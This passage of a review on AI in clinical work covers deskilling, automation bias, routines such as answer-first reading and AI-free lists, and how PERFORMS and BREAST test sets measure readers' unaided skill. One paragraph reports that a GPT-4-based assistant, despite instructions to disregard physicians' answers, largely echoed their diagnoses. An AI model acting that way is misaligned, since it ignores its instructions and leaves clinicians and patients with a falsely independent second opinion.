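In one discussion, an oncologist asked what would happen when the AI failed "and we've forgotten how to think?" Participants then described near-misses that they had not previously connected with skill loss. These could have been the most important finding, but without the details, nobody can judge whether a clinician had lost a skill, trusted a wrong output or made a mistake that people also made before AI.

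The clinicians' accounts still deserve some weight, because they came from several professions and people may notice a change in their own thinking before any test detects it. But the researchers asked directly about fading skills, and they write that the accounts "confirmed our hypothesis". Some participants also feared staff cuts and saw evidence of the AI's limits as a way to protect their jobs. These factors don't make the accounts false, but they could have made reports of decline easier to collect than reports of unchanged skill.

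As with the Polish endoscopists, the change came so quickly that new habits seem at least as likely to explain it as lost ability. For example, a dosimetrist may stop after one plan but still know how to make four.

### Showing colleagues' reasoning

When clinicians raised these concerns, Ehsan and colleagues added a display to RadPlan that showed who had changed a plan, what they had changed, when and why. The display could include facts the software had no access to, such as a foreign patient's visa limiting the time for treatment. Managers could not see these records, and clinicians could hide their names.

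Participants said that seeing colleagues overrule the AI made them less inclined to accept its plans automatically and helped them maintain their manual skills. One oncologist said his team had caught 23 dose-limit violations in one month that the AI had missed. The team used its records to argue successfully against a staff reduction.

The display probably helped people question the software, but there is much less reason to think it preserved their planning skills. Reading why a colleague changed a plan is not the same practice as making a plan. The display had also been in use for several weeks by the third workshop, around the middle of the year, so the dosimetrists who reported getting slower in month nine did so after it was introduced. They might have declined further without it, but the study had no comparison group.

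### Early warnings and recovery

Ehsan and colleagues then worked with the participants to devise a framework for noticing when people rely too much on AI, stopping the problem from spreading and rebuilding skills. For example, if a clinician approved a borderline plan immediately, a red dot would appear and a colleague would review the plan with the AI off. The colleague's reasons would be recorded. The team would also make alternative plans without AI once a month and keep a list of complex cases that it would not automate.

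Some clinicians had already started their own routines. One planned at least one case a week without AI. Another ran a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted RadPlan's output, and whoever came closest won a coffee. The bet is clever because it takes little time and makes people commit to a judgement before they see the output.

The warning signs need more work, because an instant approval may mean either that the clinician didn't look or that the plan was plainly good. If the red dot appeared too often on good plans, clinicians would learn to ignore it. A better alarm would combine approval speed with the difficulty of the case, or with errors that a later reviewer found.

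Nobody has shown that the framework preserves skill. Ehsan and colleagues evaluated it in two workshops, one with seven healthcare staff new to the study and one with ten people who work in software. Each group invented a scenario and imagined how the framework would help. The researchers recommend pilot projects that compare teams with and without the framework over time.

Manual practice need not take much time. Suppose a dosimetrist used to spend 100 hours a month planning 20 patients, and RadPlan cuts this by 15%, to 85 hours. If she plans one of those patients by hand, she gives up about 45 minutes of the 15 hours saved. A practice plan for a patient who already has one would add the full five hours. An administrator in the study doubted that he could win support for manual practice when the department was 15% faster, but on these figures the department would keep most of the time saved.

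### What trainees learn from corrected contours

Qian, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Auto-Contouring on Resident Education*, asked residents and faculty how auto-contouring affected training. Ghiam reports in *When it Comes to AI Auto-Contouring, Are Residents and Faculty Seeing it* that residents said they learned anatomy faster and had more time for other learning. Faculty agreed it saved time but were less convinced that residents learned anatomy faster, and they worried about deskilling. Opinions were also divided in Vorbach's survey, where 46.6% of the 163 respondents expected AI to worsen residents' understanding of anatomy on scans. Only 12% of the people invited took part, so their views may not be typical.

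Qian and colleagues also examined more than 1,500 contours of healthy organs. Residents made 97% of the edits, before the attending (the senior doctor in charge) had opened the case. This shows that residents were not simply passing the software's work along. But the figure is a share of the corrections made, so it leaves out any error that both the resident and the attending missed. Edits and opinions also can't show whether the residents could have drawn the organs themselves. Thompson summarises an earlier report from the same project, in which faculty had found errors in some auto-contours and weren't sure whether the residents had noticed them.

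Thompson, a resident at the University of Florida, reports that some programmes ban auto-contouring while others allow it without limits. Thompson drew the healthy organs by hand for the first few patients with each type of cancer, then compared those contours with the AI's, but still wonders whether they have become too reliant on the software.

Residents who draw contours before seeing the AI's can see what they would have left out, just as radiology residents can when they first draft a report unaided. *Patterns of Contouring Mistakes in the Novice Resident* (2024) reports that beginners often outline too little of the lymph nodes and leave out whole areas at risk, such as the groin nodes in anal cancer.

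Good feedback probably matters as much as drawing by hand. Trainees may wait several days for an expert's comments, according to *A real-time contouring feedback tool for consensus-based contour training*. In an abstract from the 2025 meeting of ASTRO, the American Society for Radiation Oncology, trainees who got feedback from software while they drew improved significantly. Those who used only its "verify" mode went from an average Dice score of 0.46 to 0.53, which was not a statistically significant change. The comparison suggests that software can help teach contouring without doing it for the trainee, but a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other do not prove that the groups differed.

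### Grading residents' contours

A head and neck team in the United States has shown one way to track a resident's progress. In a study published in Applied Radiation Oncology (2025), Toesca, Gagneur and colleagues had at least two attendings review each resident's target contours. The attendings graded the contours 0 if they needed no change, 1 if they needed a minor revision and 2 if they needed a major one that could affect the patient. Between 2018 and 2024, they graded 218 cases from six residents.

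An average grade can hide dangerous errors. A resident whose contours all need minor changes averages 1, and so does a resident who gets half of them right and makes serious errors in the rest. But because only three grades are possible, the mean and standard deviation (SD) together reveal roughly how many cases needed major revision:

share graded 2 ≈ (SD² + mean² − mean) ÷ 2

| Year of specialty training | Cases | Mean grade | SD | Estimated share needing major revision |
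|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 48 | 1.43 | 0.71 | 56% |
| Second | 98 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 32% |
| Third | 40 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 39% |
| Fourth | 32 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 10% |

The means fell steadily, but the share of serious errors seems to have stayed high until the final year. There were so few residents, and the cases varied so much in difficulty, that the apparent rise in the third year may not be real. Still, a programme that relied on the mean could overestimate how safe its third-year residents were.

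The mean improved most between the first and second years, when the number of cases doubled. The researchers take this as a sign that practice leads to improvement, which is plausible. But the residents also had another year of teaching, and the attendings knew whose work they were grading and may have expected more senior residents to do better.

The residents had auto-contouring during the study, so their grades do not measure unaided skill. A department could measure it by grading a few cases that residents contour entirely by hand. Neither this study nor ELAISA tested whether long use of AI had changed how well people contour without it, and no published study appears to have done so.

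### The Royal College's guidance

The Royal College of Radiologists, which also represents clinical oncologists in the UK, published guidance in November 2024 that makes whoever approves an auto-contour responsible for its use. The approver is usually the oncologist, but departments can delegate the task to trained radiographers or dosimetrists.

The college wants reviewers to check each structure on every slice and from three directions, starting with the targets and the organs close to them. If each structure spans 30 slices in each direction and a reviewer spends one second on each slice, checking 20 structures takes half an hour. The college also asks for protected time for checking, which makes sense given this workload. If a department used all the time AI saves to treat more patients, its staff would be unable to follow the guidance.

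Everyone who approves contours must be able to draw them by hand and maintain that ability. The college says that in a highly automated department, this may mean drawing some cases without AI. Trainees must have opportunities to draw real patients' contours by hand, and departments need a fully manual way of working in case the software fails. The college also suggests collecting examples of the software's mistakes for new users to study.

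The guidance is much more specific about testing software than about testing clinicians. Departments should try a new system on at least 20 local cases for each treatment protocol and recheck it at least once a year against a library of test scans. For clinicians, the college asks for training, continuing education and peer review, but it doesn't specify how many cases they should contour by hand or how to detect a decline in their skill. No study supports a particular number of cases, but departments could also use the library of test scans to test clinicians once a year.

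For healthy organs, the measured benefits of AI currently outweigh a loss of skill that nobody has yet measured. Drawing everything by hand again would bring back some of the gross errors that AI prevented in ELAISA. Practice time is scarce, and software usually outlines the lungs well, so the time would be better spent on small organs beside the target, unusual anatomy and the target itself, where mistakes do the most harm and software is least dependable. Residents need to practise on a wider range of structures, because someone who has never drawn a normal organ will find it harder to recognise one that the software has drawn badly.

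## Reading routines that keep the skill in use

Few departments can spare clinicians for long periods of practice, so most proposals for preserving skill build practice into ordinary work. The table lists six such routines.

| Routine | What the clinician practises | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Independent first read | The whole reading, on every case | Accuracy and time on the day |
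| AI on request | The whole reading, on cases where she doesn't ask | Accuracy and time on the day |
| AI-free lists | The whole reading, in set sessions | Nothing directly |
| Disagreement review | Working out why she or the software was wrong | Nothing directly |
| Practice cases with known AI errors | Noticing wrong outputs | How often people follow errors, but hardly whether practice helps |
| Rotation through unselected cases | Recognising ordinary normal cases | How case mix shifts the decision threshold |

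No trial appears to have tested whether any of these routines prevents deskilling. The VietNamNet news article *AI có làm 'thoái hóa kỹ năng' bác sĩ?* made the same point in March 2026.

### Answering before the AI output appears

In an independent first read, a radiologist opens the scan with the AI output hidden, searches it and records her findings. She then turns the output on, rechecks the image wherever the output differs from her findings, and signs the report. In concurrent reading, she sees the output from the start. *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* notes that many approved products follow the answer-first order. It also describes an arrangement in which the person judges only the spots the software selects, much as cervical screeners do.

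A radiologist who commits to an answer before seeing the AI's output practises searching, recognition and judgement on every case. This also leaves a record of what the radiologist could do alone, which is useful for formal assessment.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders among 19 veterinary radiologists. They all read the same 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present in each. Eleven saw the AI output from the start, and eight gave their own answers before seeing it. The researchers favoured X-rays on which experts had disagreed, to make the task harder.

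| | AI visible from the start | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per X-ray | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |
| Mean time per X-ray | 189 seconds | 191 seconds |

*Only for findings on which the researchers expected experts to agree.

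The radiologists who answered first followed the AI less, which made them more accurate when it was wrong but less accurate when it was right. Their overall accuracy was therefore almost the same as the other group's. With so few people, their four-point advantage on cases the AI got wrong could easily be chance.

Answering first didn't take much longer, although Fogliato and colleagues had expected it to. But the radiologists' average times ranged from just over a minute per X-ray to more than six minutes, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference. Those who answered first also found the AI less useful, and fewer of them felt it made them faster or more confident. That is understandable, because reopening a finished case takes effort and the software usually just confirms the answer.

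The routine's main weakness was that the radiologists hardly ever changed their minds. After seeing the AI output, the answer-first group revised only 70 of 10,560 decisions, and reversed about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. They should have reversed many more. Each decision was a yes or no, so in every disagreement either the radiologist or the AI was right. If they disagreed on 11% of findings and the AI was 4 points more accurate overall, then the AI was right on about 7.5% and the radiologist on 3.5%. The AI was therefore right in about two-thirds of the disagreements. (The researchers judged accuracy by a majority vote of experts, who often disagreed among themselves.)

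Fogliato and colleagues suggest that this happens because people tend to look for evidence that supports a decision they have already made, and regret reversing one even when doing so improves the result. But people don't always stick to their first decision. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists made a diagnosis and then saw the AI's suggestions. Each corrected between 35% and 47% of their wrong diagnoses, though they sometimes abandoned correct ones too.

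Experiments on lay people have also given mixed results. In one cited by Fogliato and colleagues, answering first made people less likely to follow wrong AI advice. In another it slightly improved their predictions, and in a third it made no difference. In Filippo Pesapane's mammography experiment, described earlier, forming an opinion first made little difference to how often radiologists followed altered advice. Committing to an answer first probably weakens the influence of AI advice somewhat, but it is no guarantee against automation bias.

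The first read can also become a formality. A tired radiologist who knows that the AI's marks are coming may satisfy the rule by glancing at the scan, recording "normal" and waiting for the software to correct her. A department could check for this by comparing how long its radiologists spend on each scan before and after they turn on the AI output.

### A trial with 70 physicians

A larger trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), tested the order of human and AI opinions using written cases instead of images. It recruited 70 US-licensed physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, who had an hour to work through up to six cases. For each case, they gave possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. The AI was a version of GPT-4, an older language model, with instructions for working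 with a doctor.

The researchers randomly assigned sessions to one of two orders. In one, 27 physicians could use the AI's analysis from the start. In the other, 43 first answered using ordinary sources such as Google, then pasted their answers into the AI system, read its response and kept or revised their answers.

The average score was 85% with AI as the first opinion, 82% with AI as the second opinion and 75% with conventional resources. The 75% is the score of the 43 physicians' first answers, before they used the AI, rather than that of a separate group. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from the score of either group of physicians using it.

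Physicians who saw the AI first scored 3 points higher than those who saw it second, but the confidence interval runs from about 2 points in favour of AI second to 8 points in favour of AI first, so the gap could be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, and chance is a less likely explanation for that. The AI-first group was also faster, averaging 631 seconds per case against 688. That difference was not significant either, but six physicians in the group that answered before seeing the AI had skipped some of the steps. Without them, that group averaged 723 seconds, and the difference of about a minute and a half was significant.

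Physicians who answered before consulting the AI were much more willing to change their minds than the veterinary radiologists. After they consulted it, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

However, the AI's second opinion was less independent than it looked. The researchers checked how often the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 58 cases. It did so in 3% of cases when the AI went first and in 48% when it had received the physician's answers, despite instructions to disregard them. An AI that repeats a physician's mistake is not much use as a check. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) examines the same problem, using a chatbot that asks clinicians whether they want to share their assessment before it starts its own analysis.

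Software that marks lesions can avoid this by analysing the scan before anyone reads it. The risk is greater with chatbots that draft reports or discuss a case. A department that wants its clinicians to answer first should store their answers where the chatbot can't read them until it has finished its own analysis.

### Why the best order for today may be worse for skill

Everett and colleagues scored the answers that physicians gave with the AI's help but did not later test the physicians without it, so the trial cannot show which order would make them better diagnosticians. A physician who answers before seeing the AI's five possible diagnoses has to think of diagnoses herself, as she must when the AI leaves out the right one. If she sees the list first, she only has to choose from it, which could improve her answers today but give her less of the practice she needs.

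The veterinary experiment gives a rough idea of how large this trade-off might be in image reading. Concurrent reading gained 2 points when the AI was right and lost 4 points when it was wrong. If *a* is the share of AI outputs that are right, then:

gain from concurrent reading = 2 × *a* − 4 × (1 − *a*)

Concurrent reading performs better if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time, as any tool worth buying should be. With an AI that is right 94% of the time, the gain is about 1.6 points.

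This assumes that concurrent readers remain 62% accurate when the AI is wrong. If they slowly lost skill while the answer-first readers stayed at 66%, the gain from concurrent reading would shrink. It would disappear if the concurrent readers' accuracy on AI errors fell to about 35%, which would be a very large loss of skill. On average accuracy alone, the case for answering first is therefore weaker than its supporters suggest. The case is stronger when the AI's errors do more harm than its correct answers do good, for example when it saves a few unnecessary follow-up scans but occasionally misses a cancer.

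For trainees, answering first is better, because they have a whole career to use what they learn and a supervisor checks their answers. For an experienced radiologist with a queue of urgent scans, concurrent reading may be better if the software is reliable. Nobody has tested how either recommendation affects later unaided performance.

### Opening the AI output only on request

In this routine, the AI output stays hidden unless the clinician clicks a button. She reads the case and opens the output only if she wants help. When she leaves it closed, she does all the work herself and also practises judging when she needs a second opinion.

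In earlier experiments that Fogliato and colleagues review, people relied less on AI and performed better, but took longer, when they had to ask for its output or when it loaded slowly while they worked.

The routine can fail because pressing a button is easy. The residents in Brescia who could choose whether to see the AI's scores asked for them on 70% of X-rays, and a busy clinician might ask on nearly all. Even a disciplined clinician will probably ask for help on the hard cases and read the easy ones alone, so she practices on the cases where she needs it least. An overconfident clinician may not ask at all.

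Alternatively, the software can use selective prediction, which withholds its answer when confidence is low, so that clinicians diagnose the difficult cases themselves. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) looked at cases in which the AI was wrong. Clinicians were right in 63% of them without AI, 53% with AI and 62% when the AI could withhold its answer, so withholding removed most of the harm from the AI's errors. However, according to the paper's full title, selective prediction also increased false negatives. One possible reason is that clinicians treat a missing answer as a sign that nothing is wrong, so the screen should state that the software has not assessed the case.

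### Scheduled AI-free lists

A department could turn off the AI for one list of scans a week, such as Tuesday morning's. The radiologist then reads the scans, takes the measurements and writes the reports herself. Van de Sande and colleagues, writing about colonoscopy, call this "deliberate AI-off practice" and say it can take place in routine work or in simulation. In another letter on the same study, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend periodic sessions without AI for trainees. The pathologist Amal Asar has proposed something similar for her specialty.

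The department should turn off the automatic measurements and draft reports as well as the marks, because the study of airline pilots suggested that practising only part of a task may not preserve skill in the rest. It should also choose the lists at random, because people who choose their own practice may pick quiet days and easy scans.

Detection fell in the Polish colonoscopy study even though the endoscopists regularly worked without AI. The Yokohama doctors also alternated but showed no such decline. If AI caused the drop in Poland, having days without it was not enough to prevent it. Perhaps the doctors needed to treat those days as practice, searching deliberately and getting feedback on what they had missed.

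### Do patients lose out?

If AI improves diagnosis, patients whose scans a clinician reads without it may be worse off. In Kim's aneurysm experiment, the nine radiologists together found 88% of aneurysms without the software and 97% with it. At those rates, a department that read a tenth of its scans without the software would find about 96% overall. That is nine fewer aneurysms for every 1,000 patients who had one than if it used the software on every scan. The test scans were not typical of a clinic, but patients whose scans were read without the software would have good reason to object.

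*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports on 5,264 readings that pathologists did with AI. They corrected 477 diagnoses (9.1%) that they had got wrong without it, and became less accurate in 32 (0.6%). At those rates, a department that did 1,000 readings without AI would lose about 91 corrections and avoid about six errors.

It is less certain that patients lose out when clinicians work without other AI tools. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two colleagues point out that AI raised adenoma detection in several randomised trials but that many observational studies found no benefit. Patients lose little when a clinician works without a tool that nobody has shown to help them.

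In image reading, clinicians can avoid most of this loss of skill by reading unaided first, then turning on the AI output before they sign. The radiologist gets practice, and the patient's images are still checked with the software. A pathologist can do the same with a slide, and a radiation oncologist can draw a contour before comparing it with the software's. An endoscopist can't do this without repeating the examination.

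But patients benefit from the AI output only if the clinician takes it seriously. The veterinary radiologists usually kept their own answers, and those who had answered first were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. A department could therefore require a second person to review any unresolved disagreement that would change the patient's treatment.

### What unaided practice costs in time

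Suppose a radiologist has scans that would take her 100 hours to read alone, and AI cuts this to 80. If she reads 10% of them unaided, those take 10 hours and the other 90% take 72, for a total of 82. The saving falls from 20% to 18%. In general:

saving with practice = saving with AI × (1 − share read unaided)

Looking at the AI output before signing would add a little more time. If it added 5% to the time spent on the unaided scans, the total would be 82.5 hours and the saving 17.5%.

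A 20% reduction in reading time is realistic for some tasks. In *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI*, six radiologists looked for liver lesions on CT. AI cut their median reading time from 38 seconds to 30 when they had to report every lesion, and from 18 seconds to 17 when they reported only suspected metastases. Kim and colleagues found that AI software cut the average time to read an aneurysm scan by 24%, from 179 seconds to 136.

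Other results vary widely. *Improving Early Prostate Cancer Detection Through Artificial Intelligence* lists one study in which AI cut the time per case from 170 seconds to 66, another in which it made almost no difference and a third in which it added more than half a minute. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, AI increased a junior radiologist's time from 107 seconds to 122 and a senior radiologist's from 89 to 103, so unaided practice would save time with a tool like that.

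The 10% in this example is arbitrary. No study appears to have compared different amounts of unaided practice, so the right amount is unknown. It probably depends on the task and the person's experience. The closest precedent is the American Society of Cytopathology's advice that screeners review at least 15% of slides in full, which is meant to keep them finding abnormalities while they use the computer. Researchers could study the question by randomly assigning radiologists to read 0%, 10% or 30% of their scans unaided and testing all of them without AI a year later.

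### Reviewing disagreements against the final diagnosis

For this routine, a department keeps the clinician's first answer, the AI output and the signed report. When a biopsy result or follow-up scan arrives for a case where her answer differed from the AI's, she reviews the case. If she missed a nodule that the AI marked, she works out whether she never looked there or saw it and dismissed it. If the AI was wrong, she looks for what might have caused the error.

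This gives her the feedback that perceptual learning requires and lets her learn from a correct diagnosis instead of the software's opinion. It could also reveal patterns, such as a tool often failing in patients who have had surgery. Casu recommends that laboratories track who overturned whom and who was right. The advice is sensible, but nobody seems to have tested whether following it makes pathologists more accurate.

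Such reviews miss cases in which the clinician and the AI make the same mistake. In the lung pathology study, the AI showed a wrong diagnosis in 120 readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched it in 93 of them. A review that compared the AI's diagnosis with the signed report would have skipped all 93. Comparing it with the pathologist's unaided diagnosis would have caught 12 of these, because the pathologist had been right before seeing the AI's answer. In the other 81, the pathologist's unaided diagnosis was already wrong, and some of those errors were probably the same as the AI's. The department should therefore also review a random sample of cases in which the clinician and the AI agreed.

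The final diagnosis can also be hard to get, because patients whose scans look normal rarely have a biopsy. A radiologist who dismisses an AI mark may therefore wait years to learn whether she was right, or never find out.

Reviewing every disagreement may also take too long. The veterinary radiologists disagreed with the AI on about 11% of 33 findings, or three to four per X-ray. At that rate, a radiologist reading 50 X-rays a day would have about 180 disagreements to review. Departments with such tools would have to focus on disagreements that could change treatment.

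### Practising on cases with known AI errors

A department can also collect cases its software got wrong and mix them with cases it got right. Clinicians read each case with the AI output visible, decide whether to accept it, and then see the correct diagnosis. This gives them practice at noticing errors, which they otherwise get little chance to do with a good tool.

The set of mammograms that Dratsch and colleagues used could serve as a model, but they designed it to measure automation bias and did not test whether practice reduced that bias. Casu calls for professional education that includes cases in which "the AI is demonstrably wrong". He co-founded a company that develops pathology software, though the recommendation doesn't obviously favour his product.

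Teachers can make up errors for practice instead of waiting for the software to make enough of them. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Wrong advice made participants less accurate whatever its label. Made-up errors may therefore be good enough for practice, although real ones also show how a particular tool fails.

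If most of the errors are false marks, clinicians will practise dismissing marks but not searching for what the software missed, and Taib's experienced readers found that searching much harder. If all the errors are glaring, the practice may be too easy, since it was moderate errors that misled the residents in Brescia. The set also needs updating whenever a new version of the software makes different mistakes.

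Practising on sets with many AI errors could also make clinicians too suspicious. In a set like Dratsch's, 30% of the suggestions are wrong. If the department's own software is wrong in 5% of cases, a clinician who still expects the training error rate will reject good advice. But a realistic set of 40 cases would contain only two errors, too few to learn much from. A sensible compromise is to have clinicians practise on a set with many errors, then tell them the software's real error rate and have them read a more realistic set.

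### Rotating through unselected cases

Where AI triage removes the cases most likely to be normal, a department can send some of its readers an unselected list for a week or a month. These readers would see the ordinary mix of cases, so they would keep practising how to recognise normal variation and get used to the decision threshold they would need if the triage software failed.

The evidence for this routine is the research on prevalence and reading volume described earlier. It suggests that a triaged list changes how people read, but it doesn't show that reading an occasional unselected list would keep them skilled.

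Reading unselected cases would at least take little extra time. In the stricter breast screening arrangement described earlier, software clears two-thirds of women without a human reading. If a radiologist read 200 unselected mammograms a year, the software would have cleared about 133 of them. At 25 seconds each, roughly the time Taib's readers took for a mammogram without marks, those 133 would take less than an hour a year. No patient would lose anything, because these women would get an extra human reading.

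The same 200 mammograms would include only about one cancer, so rotation does little to maintain a reader's skill at finding cancers. Moving between lists could also cause errors if a radiologist keeps using the threshold that suited the previous list. Longer blocks would give her time to adjust. Mixing the unselected mammograms into the triaged list would be easier to organise, but cancer would still be unusually common on the combined list, so she would get no practice reading at the ordinary cancer rate.

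### What hospitals had adopted by late 2026

*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that, by the end of October 2026, some hospitals were introducing safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement. One example is Banner Health, a US health system whose president of academic delivery has warned that AI may be quietly eroding clinical skills. *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that Banner scrutinises every AI tool before its trainees can use it. Trainees can still lose practice by using good tools, although this vetting should keep out some bad ones.

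Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, reported in November that Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, was still asking which skills clinicians need to retain. "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable," he said.

Clear examples of the six routines in everyday use are rarer. The MASAI trial required radiologists to read the images before turning on the AI's marks, but that rule applied only within the study. The weekly case without AI in Ehsan's study was one clinician's own idea. No published survey appears to show how many departments schedule lists without AI or require an independent first read.

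*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* labels each of its recommendations to sonographers by its basis: a formal requirement, a consensus, direct evidence from ultrasound, evidence from another field or the author's own judgement. With evidence this thin, hospitals could usefully label their own rules in the same way. An independent first read would be labelled as having some direct evidence about accuracy on the day, and a 10% quota of AI-free reading would be labelled as judgement.

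## Measuring each clinician's unaided skill

A department that sets aside time for unaided reading will want to know whether its clinicians are keeping their skill. Most departments already audit their work by comparing reports with what later happened to the patients. But once clinicians read every case with AI, these audits measure the clinician and the software together.

Suppose software marks 90% of cancers and a radiologist accepts all of those marks. She also finds 70% of the cancers that the software leaves unmarked. Together they find:

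90% + (10% × 70%) = 97%

If she later finds only 40% of the unmarked cancers, the joint figure is still 94%. Her detection rate for these cancers has fallen by 30 percentage points, but the joint figure has fallen by only 3. It is also better than the 85% she might have achieved alone before AI, so her managers have no reason to investigate. Even if they noticed the drop, they couldn't tell from the audit whether she had lost skill or had stopped searching unmarked mammograms carefully.

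### Why routine counts are too small

A radiologist who reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year, with 8 cancers per 1,000, sees about 40 cancers. The number needed to compare her sensitivity in two periods is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of cancers in each period, and p₁ and p₂ are her sensitivities before and after. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, the chance of concluding that her sensitivity has changed when it hasn't. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting a real change from p₁ to p₂.

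| Fall in sensitivity | Cancers needed in each period | Years per period at 40 cancers a year |
|---|---|---|
| 85% to 80% | about 900 | 23 |
| 85% to 75% | about 250 | 6 |
| 85% to 70% | 118 | 3 |
| 97% to 94% (radiologist and software together) | about 750 | 19 |

Comparing one year before AI with one year after would reliably detect a drop in the clinician's sensitivity only if it fell from 85% to about 58% or lower. The comparison would have less than a 10% chance of detecting a fall to 80%.

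In practice the problem is worse, because missed cancers are found late or never. Some are diagnosed between screening rounds, which in England are three years apart. England's *Breast screening* guidance calls these interval cancers. Only first readings count as independent, because second readers can often see the first opinion. If half of her 5,000 readings are first readings, only about 20 cancers a year can be used to measure her unaided skill.

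Readers elsewhere may see even fewer cancers. Australian screening radiologists must read at least 2,000 mammograms a year, according to *Look how far we have come* (Trieu, Mello-Thoms and colleagues, 2023), a review by the team behind an Australian testing programme. At 5.5 cancers per 1,000, a typical rate among the Australian readers in a study discussed below, that is 11 cancers a year. Pathology has the same problem, as the NHS's *National breast screening pathology audit* (2025) found that many pathologists and laboratories still handle few screening cases.

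### Rereading the same cases and pooling readers

A reader's results vary partly because some cancers are harder to see than others. If she reads the same cancers in both periods, that source of variation largely disappears. The number of cancers she must read twice is then approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D − d²) ÷ d²

The fall in sensitivity is d, and D is the share of cancers that she finds in one reading but not the other. If she finds 10% of the cancers only in the first reading and another 5% only in the second, then D is 15% and d is 5%. She then needs about 460 cancers instead of 900 in each period, which is still far too many for one person.

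A clinician tested twice on the same cases may also remember them. A department can avoid this by giving half of its readers set A before AI and set B afterwards, and the other half the reverse. That way, nobody reads a case twice, and any difference in difficulty between the sets cancels out in the average.

Pooling readers helps more. If each reads 40 cancers before and 40 after, 23 readers are enough to detect an average fall from 85% to 80%. About 30 are needed if the true changes vary between readers with a standard deviation of 5 points. But an average fall of 5 points could mean that all 30 readers lost 5 points, or that six lost 25 points each and the rest lost nothing.

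### How PERFORMS and BREAST work

Test sets avoid the long wait for cancers by including many in a short session. The UK scheme, PERFORMS, began around 1991. Chen, James and colleagues (2023) state in *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening* that every UK breast screening reader must take part. The organisers issue 60 cases twice a year.

UK screening centres contribute the cases, and the organisers and ten expert radiologists choose among them. They favour difficult cases, and typically about 35% of those chosen have cancer, or 21 in a set of 60. Biopsies confirm the cancers, and a mammogram counts as normal only if the woman's next one, three years later, is also normal. Local staff load the images onto a workstation familiar to the reader, who records the findings in a web application, according to PERFORMS.

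At the end of the set, the reader sees which cases she got right, with the experts' comments on each. After everyone has finished, she can compare her results with those of her colleagues nationally. The organisers flag anyone whose cancer detection or AUC (a measure of how well she separates cancers from other cases) is far below the rest. The cut-off is the 25th percentile minus one and a half times the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If those percentiles were 80% and 90%, the cut-off would be 65%. The organisers tell the reader and the regional quality assurance office, and this can lead to a review of her practice or further training.

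This rule is good at finding a reader who has fallen behind her colleagues. But if AI weakened all readers by the same amount, the cut-off would fall too, and the scheme would flag nobody new.

Australia's BREAST programme, which dates from 2011, is similar. *Radiologist Self-training* describes yearly sets of 60 mammograms that take about two hours, at a workshop or online. About 20 typically have cancer. Readers mark where they think each cancer is, so the programme can report lesion sensitivity (the share of cancers marked in the right place) as well as ordinary sensitivity, specificity and AUC. Australian screening authorities recommend the programme as professional development. According to *Global Radiomic Features from Mammography for Predicting Difficult-To-Interpret Normal Cases*, a service's lead radiologist can also refer a reader to the programme.

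Test sets are still small. If a reader finds 85% of 21 cancers, the margin of error from chance alone is about 15 percentage points either way. Two PERFORMS sets a year contain about as many cancers as a year of ordinary screening. Their advantages are that the answers are known at once, everyone reads the same cases, and organisers can keep the AI switched off.

### How well test scores predict clinical work

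Researchers compared PERFORMS results with the 2013 to 2016 screening records of 452 readers in England. Readers who found more cancers in the test tended to find more in practice, but the correlation was only 0.18. It was 0.15 for recall rates and 0.26 for the share of recalled women who had cancer. Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 7% of the differences between readers.

These figures probably understate how good the test is, because clinical records are an unreliable measure of skill too. Readers could enter the study with as few as 4,500 first readings over three years, or about 35 cancers. At that volume, equally skilled readers' detection rates would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.3 per 1,000 women. The actual standard deviation was 1.55, so most of the variation would be chance, which no test could predict.

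PERFORMS was more useful for finding weak readers. The 56 readers it had flagged at least once found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women in practice, compared with 7.9 for the others, although the two groups' recall rates were about the same. But the groups overlapped a great deal. If detection rates follow a bell curve, about a third of the flagged readers did better than the average unflagged one. A low score is therefore a reason to look further at a reader's work, but weak grounds for restricting it.

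*Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2019) sorted 447 readers by how many cancers they found and how many women they recalled in practice. Readers with high detection had better AUC scores than those with low detection and high recall, whether their own recall was high or low.

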